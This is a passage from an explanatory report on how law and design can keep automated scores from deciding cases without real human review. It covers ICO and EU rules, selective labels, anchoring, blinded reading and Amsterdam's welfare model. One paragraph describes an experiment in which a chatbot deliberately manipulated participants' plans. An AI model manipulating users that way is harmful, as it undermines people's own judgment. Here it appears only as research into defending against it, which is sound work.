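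The Act also now lets companies automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as data about health. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a person to intervene. A British company that fails the test therefore takes on these extra duties, whereas a company in the EU needs an exception to make the automated decision at all.

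Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what counts as meaningful human review. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's limits, and take account of the relevant data. They should review every decision this way before it takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough. The officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would have struggled to meet this standard, because nobody told them why the model had picked a file.

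The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to hiring. In its case study, software labels job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager issued them. The law can therefore treat two applicants for the same job differently, depending on how closely the manager reviewed each one.

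Most of the employers the ICO contacted thought they were using their tools only to support decisions. But the ICO found that many managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers, especially when there were a lot of applications. The same pattern occurs in review queues, except that here the people at the bottom of the list suffer the consequence.

EPIC, a US privacy group, objected that the ICO's guidance could leave a "massive loophole" if a person presses a button while software makes the meaningful decisions. The hiring case study largely resolves this on paper, since it treats a decision made that way as automated. Enforcement would still be difficult because a regulator would have to show what the manager read.

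The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO is also preparing a code that courts will have to take into account. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that change what counts as meaningful involvement.

The test for British intelligence services is much weaker. A decision about someone counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The Act doesn't require anyone to use that opportunity.

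The ICO's draft also treats some triage as a decision. *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of hospital software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The ICO regards the sorting itself as automated decision-making if nobody is meaningfully involved. So a score may amount to a decision even if it only orders work. A patient's place in the queue can matter in itself, because someone who waits too long in an emergency department can die before a doctor reaches the right diagnosis.

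### Preparatory tasks and automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

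Awareness is probably the least useful of these. Police officers who knew that a facial recognition match was only a lead still made arrests based on one. The power to reverse an output matters more, but Article 14 sets no minimum reading time and no standard for how many errors reviewers should catch. It is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate.

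Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, even if the system is used for triage, which sounds like a preparatory task. Software that finds duplicate job applications might qualify, but software that ranks applicants by suitability would not. SCHUFA's claim that it only helped banks prepare their decisions would fail too, because credit scoring is a form of profiling.

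None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them with a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The general date had been 2 August 2026.

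### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement when a user complains about an online platform's decision. Article 20(6), in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Platforms must also give reasons and promptly reverse mistakes.

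Under Article 20(6), platforms can still use software to make the original decision, so a user who doesn't complain may never get a human decision. Meta's software removed the Gaza hospital video and then rejected the appeal, which is the kind of process the article forbids for users in the EU.

It is less clear how much a person must do. "Supervision" could mean that someone reads each complaint, or that a qualified manager oversees software that drafts the answers while staff approve them in bulk.

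A platform that complies with this article must still comply with the GDPR. Guidelines from the board of EU data protection authorities, EDPB (2025), note that finding and removing illegal content may involve personal data. A platform could therefore handle complaints properly and still break Article 22 of the GDPR when it first bans the user.

### The US rule for triage software

The US rule for software that prioritises medical scans limits what the software can show the doctor, rather than regulating how carefully the doctor reads the scans. The FDA allows this software to identify or prioritise urgent images, but not to provide any other information from its analysis. Software that helps doctors assess lesions for cancer belongs to a separate class, defined in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*.

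FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* reproduces the requirement that developers test both the effectiveness of triage, such as whether doctors reach urgent images sooner, and the diagnostic accuracy of the underlying algorithm. Developers must also break down the results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

One product in this class shows why the limits are useful. According to Innolitics, it flags 6.37% of screening mammograms and catches 84.4% of those with cancer. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, it would flag about 64 of the 1,000, and about four of those 64 would have cancer. A flag would therefore be right about one time in 15, which is enough to justify reading a scan sooner but far too little for a diagnosis. The software would also leave about one cancer in six unflagged, so it matters that the rule keeps unflagged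 scans on the reading list.

A regulator can check these limits before a company sells the software, which is much easier than finding out later how closely each doctor read the scans. But the limits can't stop a doctor from treating a flag as a diagnosis or hurrying through unflagged scans.

### An account closed in ten seconds

Suppose the chat service's software gives a conversation a score of 0.96 and highlights one message. A reviewer opens the case and closes the user's account within ten seconds. At 240 words a minute, the reviewer has read at most 40 words.

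| Rule | What it depends on | Did a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether anyone meaningfully weighed the case | Unsettled, but probably not if the reviewer just applied the score |
| SCHUFA judgment | Whether the score largely determines the outcome | The score may itself be the decision if closure nearly always follows; unsettled for in-house scores |
| UK general test, as the ICO's draft reads it | Whether the reviewer considered the relevant data and could change the result | Probably not, unless those 40 words were enough to judge the case |
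| UK intelligence services test | Whether a person had an opportunity to influence the result | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | How a platform decides a complaint | Doesn't apply until the user complains |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can oversee a high-risk system | Doesn't answer this, and probably doesn't cover the software |
| US triage class | What the software shows a doctor | Doesn't apply outside medical imaging |

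None of these rules sets a minimum time. A reviewer who spends ten seconds reading a one-line threat and considering what it means has probably made a decision. If the conversation is long and the next message explains that the threat comes from a novel, a ten-second review is much more like the manager in the ICO's example glancing at a red candidate.

It is also unsettled whether losing a chat account is serious enough for Article 22 or its UK replacement to apply. An Uber driver whose account is deactivated loses income. Someone who used a chat service for recipes can open an account elsewhere, but someone who ran a business through it may lose customers. If a company can't confidently tell such people apart, the ICO advises it to give all of them the safeguards.

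Even if the closure counts as automated, it may be lawful. The chat service could argue that it needs automatic bans to carry out its contract with users. If that is right, the GDPR would let it close the account first but would give the user a right to human intervention afterwards. The Digital Services Act might not add to that right, because its complaint rules cover platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a private chatbot may not be one.

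To argue that the reviewer made the decision, the company will need evidence. The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, and the ICO's draft tells them to record how a person was involved. A log that contains only a score, a click and a review time of ten seconds would support the user's case better than the company's.

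## Checks that keep a ranking from becoming a verdict

A log of reviewers' work tells a company nothing about the conversations they never open. The chat service's log covers 500 of a million conversations a day, so it shows how often reviewers find a plan to hurt someone, but not how many plans they miss. If the classifier gets worse and fewer plans reach the queue, the log will look the same as if users had made fewer plans.

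### What a queue hides

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It arises when people learn an outcome only if an earlier decision led them to look for it (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). Machine-learning researchers formalised the problem in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a version called verification bias. In that version, only some patients get the definitive test, so estimates of another test's accuracy are wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, policing, hiring and content moderation.

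In the earlier example, 100 of the day's million conversations involve a plan, and 60 of those are among the 500 that reviewers read. The service can calculate its precision (12%) but not its recall (60%), because nobody knows about the other 40 plans.

The gap gets worse if the service retrains its classifier on reviewed conversations, since the new version learns only from conversations that the old version scored high. If the service also treats unread conversations as harmless, 40 real plans a day enter the training data with the wrong label. The new version may then give even lower scores to the kinds of threat that the old version scored low. Pinterest saw a similar effect in its offline retraining test.

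A common way to correct a biased sample is to give extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble unreviewed ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the software has all the relevant information. Weighting needs some reviewed cases of every kind, and a strict cutoff leaves none from below it. People may also have chosen cases using facts the software never had, such as something a judge noticed in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then give only partial answers about whether an algorithm would do better. Reviewing a random sample avoids both problems because chance decides which cases people see.

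### Sampling the unread conversations

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 conversations, chosen at random from the 999,500 outside the queue, and find no plans. If a share *q* of the unread conversations involve a plan, the chance of this result is

$$(1-q)^{10{,}000}$$

The chance stays above 5% until *q* reaches about three in 10,000, or 300 missed plans a day. With 60 plans found, the service's recall could therefore be anywhere from 17% (60 out of 360) to 100%. The service actually misses 40 plans, and a sample of this size would contain none of them about two times in three.

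The service can learn more by sampling where missed plans are likelier. Suppose the 20,000 conversations ranked just below the queue contain 30 of the 40, which is a slightly weaker ranking than in the earlier table. A random 5,000 of them should contain seven or eight plans. Reviewers read one in four, so each plan they find stands for four. If the service samples several bands of the ranking at different rates, it can combine them:

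$$\text{missed} \approx \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,x_h \qquad\qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{\text{found}}{\text{found}+\text{missed}}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of conversations in band *h*, $n_h$ is the number reviewers read, and $x_h$ is the number of plans they find. Eight plans in the sample would imply about 32 in the band, and a recall of 60/92, or 65%. Allowing for chance, the band could contain about 16 to 60 plans, so recall within the top 20,500 conversations would probably be between 50% and 79%.

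This estimate leaves out the ten plans scattered among the remaining 979,500 conversations. If reviewers read another 5,000 of those conversations, there would be only about a 5% chance that even one contained a plan. Reports from users or police may reveal a few, but those won't be a random selection. The estimate will also be too low if reviewers overlook plans in the sample, which is a risk when plans are so rare.

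Reviewing a sample of 5,000 extra conversations would take the service's ten reviewers ten days. The service could instead give up 50 of its 500 daily places for 100 days, but if those places would have held two plans a day, it would miss about 200 plans in order to count the others. Hiring extra reviewers would be much better. Almost everyone in the sample will also be innocent, and staff will have read their private conversations only to test the software. That is a good reason to sample no more than the estimate requires, but not to skip sampling, since the service would then search people's conversations indefinitely without knowing how well the search works. Random audits are practical, at least for less private material. Pinterest already uses them on the items its software passes.

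### Deciding before seeing the score

A reviewer who opens a case and sees 0.94 at the top of the screen may be swayed by the score, and sampling doesn't prevent that. The service could hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision, then show it and allow revisions. If the service logs both decisions, it can also check how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score, and whether the changes are for the better.

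In a preregistered experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), an anchoring number had less effect on participants' estimates of quantities when they saw it after some background information instead of before, but it still had an effect. On a scale where 0 means that an estimate equals the anchor and 1 means that it is as far from the anchor as the truth is, estimates averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came later.

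The same applies to AI summaries, which a service might show beside a long conversation. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products using Amazon's AI summaries and customers' original reviews. Whichever source came first anchored people's opinions. Original reviews could still change an opinion formed from a summary, but not the other way around. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, and participants often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. Rating products is very different from deciding whether to ban someone, but the results suggest that reviewers should read the conversation before any summary of it.

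Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested whether people answer more accurately when they can try a problem before consulting AI. They gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into the same mistake. People working alone got 33% right. Those who could consult ChatGPT's prepared answers from the start got 48.8%, and those who first had a chance to answer alone got 66.7%. The last group also asked for help about twice as often, perhaps because trying the puzzle themselves had shown them it was hard. Because ChatGPT's answers were always correct, the experiment shows that deciding first can help people use good advice, but not whether it protects them from bad advice, which matters more to somebody wrongly flagged.

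In the German breast screening programme covered by *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read each scan before the software pointed out anything suspicious. If a radiologist considered a scan clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and rejected more than half, so they weren't simply deferring to the software. The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although a second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

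The alerts had drawbacks. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading scans that triggered an alert and 30 seconds reading scans the software left unclassified, though part of the difference may be because the first group was harder to read. More than 300 women came back for tests after a radiologist accepted an alert and were not diagnosed with cancer. No alert appeared when a radiologist was wrongly suspicious, so the alerts could correct only mistaken dismissals. A chat service that copied this design would ask reviewers to reconsider only when they dismissed a case, which would tend to increase bans.

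Radiologists can also influence each other. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1.1 million women in England. Two people read every scan, and only some centres hid the first reader's decision from the second. On a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had cleared her, hiding the decision made no difference. Second readers therefore seem to be influenced more by seeing a recall decision than by seeing a clearance.

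Hiding the first decision didn't clearly change the number of cancers found, and a slightly larger share of recalled women had cancer (22.1%, compared with 20.6% when the decision was visible). The comparison wasn't randomised, and first readers at the centres that hid decisions also recalled fewer women, so some of the difference comes from the centres. The first decision also came from a colleague rather than software. Still, this is good evidence that reviewers judge more independently when they can't see an earlier judgement.

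An independent second look costs money and produces its own false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a second reader to 99,013 screenings found 82 more cancers but also led to 612 more women being recalled. The first judgement is also hard to keep hidden. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK reporting systems let second readers choose to see it. At a chat service, reviewers can roughly guess a conversation's score from its place in the queue.

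### Making reviewers stop and think

Software can also interrupt a reviewer who is about to accept a recommendation, by imposing a delay or prompting the reviewer to say why it might be wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that people were less likely to follow wrong advice when given such interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, than when given explanations of the advice. But most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and an institution can't assume that all its reviewers do.

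People who are made to stop and think may also reject good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes this criticism of the earlier experiment, in which participants relied less on the AI's correct predictions as well as its wrong ones. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants also tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), six eye doctors had conflicting views of a prototype that asked them to justify decisions and consider the opposite, and the title suggests that lack of time was one reason.

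*AI Watchdog* (2026) found no benefit from adding a writing task to a warning. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. They followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the relevant moment. A group that saw the warning and also had to write a reply did not do detectably better than people with no warning. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. The writing may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message, but the researchers didn't measure attention.

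The warning that worked was about a particular message and appeared just as people were deciding. The disclaimers police forces attach to every facial recognition match are much more general. If a chat service wants to interrupt its reviewers, it would do better to point out a message that contradicts the flag than to require a paragraph of reflection on every case.

### Showing the messages behind a score

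Showing reviewers an explanation instead of the number can make a wrong score more persuasive. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled them whether the suggestions came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. Exploratory results in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggest that explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong.

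Reviewers can use the original messages to reject the software's conclusion, whereas an explanation only supports it. *CST*, a system for moderating web discussions, is built on this idea. It groups related messages within a discussion, then picks the riskiest message from each group in turn. Choosing purely by score might select three versions of the same insult and leave out a separate threat. Each message keeps its original wording and a link to its place in the thread.

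*CST* compared the two methods using the same scores and a limit of 60 messages from 20 discussions. Choosing by score found 55 harmful messages on average, and choosing across groups found 58. In a separate test, human reviewers finished at least 27.3% faster with grouped messages than with a reference display, and at least 94.7% of their decisions were correct. The tests used controlled tasks, whereas real moderators have heavier workloads and targets to meet. Faster review could give reviewers time to read more of the discussion, or give managers a reason to assign them more cases.

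Software still chooses which messages the reviewer sees first. *CST* has rules to keep negations intact and to separate attacks from replies that oppose them, because a careless excerpt can make an objection look like an insult. A reviewer at the chat service would need one-click access to the whole conversation, since the software may not select the message that mentions chapter four of a novel.

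### Shuffling the queue and planting harmless cases

Hiding the score achieves little if reviewers know that the first case of the day scored highest. The software could divide the queue into bands of 100 cases and shuffle each band, so that a case's position within its band is unrelated to its score. With ten reviewers spending about seven minutes on each case, the top-ranked conversation would wait about half an hour on average, and just over an hour at most. That is too long for a threat that names today's date, so urgent cases would need to skip the shuffle.

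*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports a trial at 46 English breast screening centres in which second readers examined scans in the opposite order from first readers, so that the two would be tired at different points. This didn't improve cancer detection, which suggests that even a sensible change of order may make no difference. However, the lists weren't ranked by suspicion, so the trial doesn't test whether shuffling stops reviewers from expecting guilt at the top.

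A supervisor can test reviewers by taking conversations that careful reviews have already found harmless, giving them high scores and adding them to the queue. If reviewers confirm five out of 50, they wrongly confirm about 10% of harmless cases with high scores, with a margin from 3% to 22%. The supervisor could also show the same conversations to other reviewers without a score. The difference between the two groups' confirmation rates would measure how much the score affects decisions, which an override rate can't do. This check is based on known mistakes by reviewers rather than on field trials of the measure.

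Fifty planted cases would take up a tenth of the reviewers' day, so a few each week would be more realistic. The service would have to make sure that a wrong answer doesn't ban a real user and that it has permission to reuse private conversations. The planted cases should be difficult, such as past false alarms, because reviewers would quickly learn to recognise easy ones and might take care only over those.

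### Equal effort for yes and no

The service could require one sentence for either answer, citing the messages that support it, so that the form doesn't favour agreement. If each sentence takes 30 seconds, writing them for the 440 daily dismissals would take less than four hours in total, or about 6% of the reviewers' time.

The evidence for making agreement and disagreement take equal effort is indirect. The closest is a weak sign that Allegheny's approval rule led screeners to follow wrong flags. *AI Watchdog* also gives some reason to doubt that writing a sentence makes anyone think harder. But equal effort is still worthwhile because it removes an incentive to agree. Making both answers a single click would also remove that incentive, but it would leave no written reasons for a later reader to check.

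### Case files and appeals without the score

A score can influence people long after the first review. If the chat service's case file contains "0.94", that number may affect the manager who approves the ban, the employee who hears the appeal and the police officer who receives the report. The service could leave the score out of the file and keep it in a separate log for auditors. Allegheny County already withholds its hotline score from investigators.

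The file should still record that software found the case. Otherwise the people who rely on the file may not know to doubt the lead, as happened with two of the police forces in Kimberlee Williams's case. Users may also have a legal right to information about the score, so a company must be able to retrieve the score even if reviewers can't see it.

Hiding the score would probably matter most in appeals, because the user is asking for a new judgement. The closest field evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues. If appeals worked like the recalls in that study, hiding the first decision would lead to about 50 more disagreements in every 1,000 cases, though some of the new decisions could be wrong.

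A ban is difficult to hide from someone handling an appeal against it. The service could mix appealed conversations into the ordinary queue, so that a new reviewer judges the messages without knowing that anyone has been banned. The reviewer would then read the user's explanation and decide whether it changes anything. This takes longer than a single reading and could prolong a wrongly banned user's wait, so the service should put appeals near the front of the queue.

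### Thresholds with an owner and an expiry date

Careful reviewers can't stop another team from using the same score for something else, so the service could keep a short written record for each threshold. The record might state, for example, that conversations above 0.93 go to a reviewer, that nobody may use this threshold to suspend accounts, and that a named manager is responsible for it. It would also list the tests that support the threshold, every change to it, and its expiry date.

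An expiry date helps prevent temporary measures, such as the thresholds Meta lowered in October 2023, from staying in place because nobody remembers to end them. It works only if something changes when the date passes. When an action threshold expires, the cases it covered should go to human review until somebody tests the threshold again. An expired review threshold should stay in force while the owner tests it, because switching it off would leave reviewers with no queue. Both arrangements take staff time, and the first could create a backlog during a crisis.

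An expiry date for the threshold isn't enough if the software or the traffic changes first. Kelly and colleagues had to reset their mammography threshold after about two weeks, and they conclude that such systems need continuous monitoring, with thresholds adjusted as conditions change. The threshold should therefore also expire when a new version of the classifier is introduced.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

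Amsterdam set out the purpose of its Smart Check model in writing and tested the model in a pilot before dropping it. Smart Check scored welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should examine, a choice caseworkers had previously made. According to the public register entry on Overheid.nl, an employee would check the selected applications, and the city would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, so a wrong flag could harm applicants even if they eventually got the money.

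The model had a selective labels problem from the start because the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, which contained no information about people nobody had investigated. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who analysed the model, found that more than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If that score meant a 56% chance that an application deserved investigation in an evenly split training set, it would mean only about a 9% chance where 7% of applications deserve investigation. The true share of applications that deserve investigation is unknown, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low.

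The city tested its model, Smart Check, more carefully than most institutions do. It first ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than citizens to be flagged wrongly. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes and found a different bias, against women and Dutch nationals. It then gave some training cases more weight and others less, which removed most of the model's bias against migrants.

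Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the improvement didn't last when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing which applications to investigate. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had treated worse.

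The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable, saying that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two journalistic accounts also disagree about how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's biases with theirs. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city gave up the comparison it most needed. It would have got a much clearer answer by having caseworkers and the model screen the same applications separately, then investigating a random sample of those that neither had flagged.

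Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients had asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

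Stopping was reasonable, since the burden was on the city to show that the model was worth using. But stopping returned the decisions to caseworkers whose biases the city had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the old process was also a decision. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
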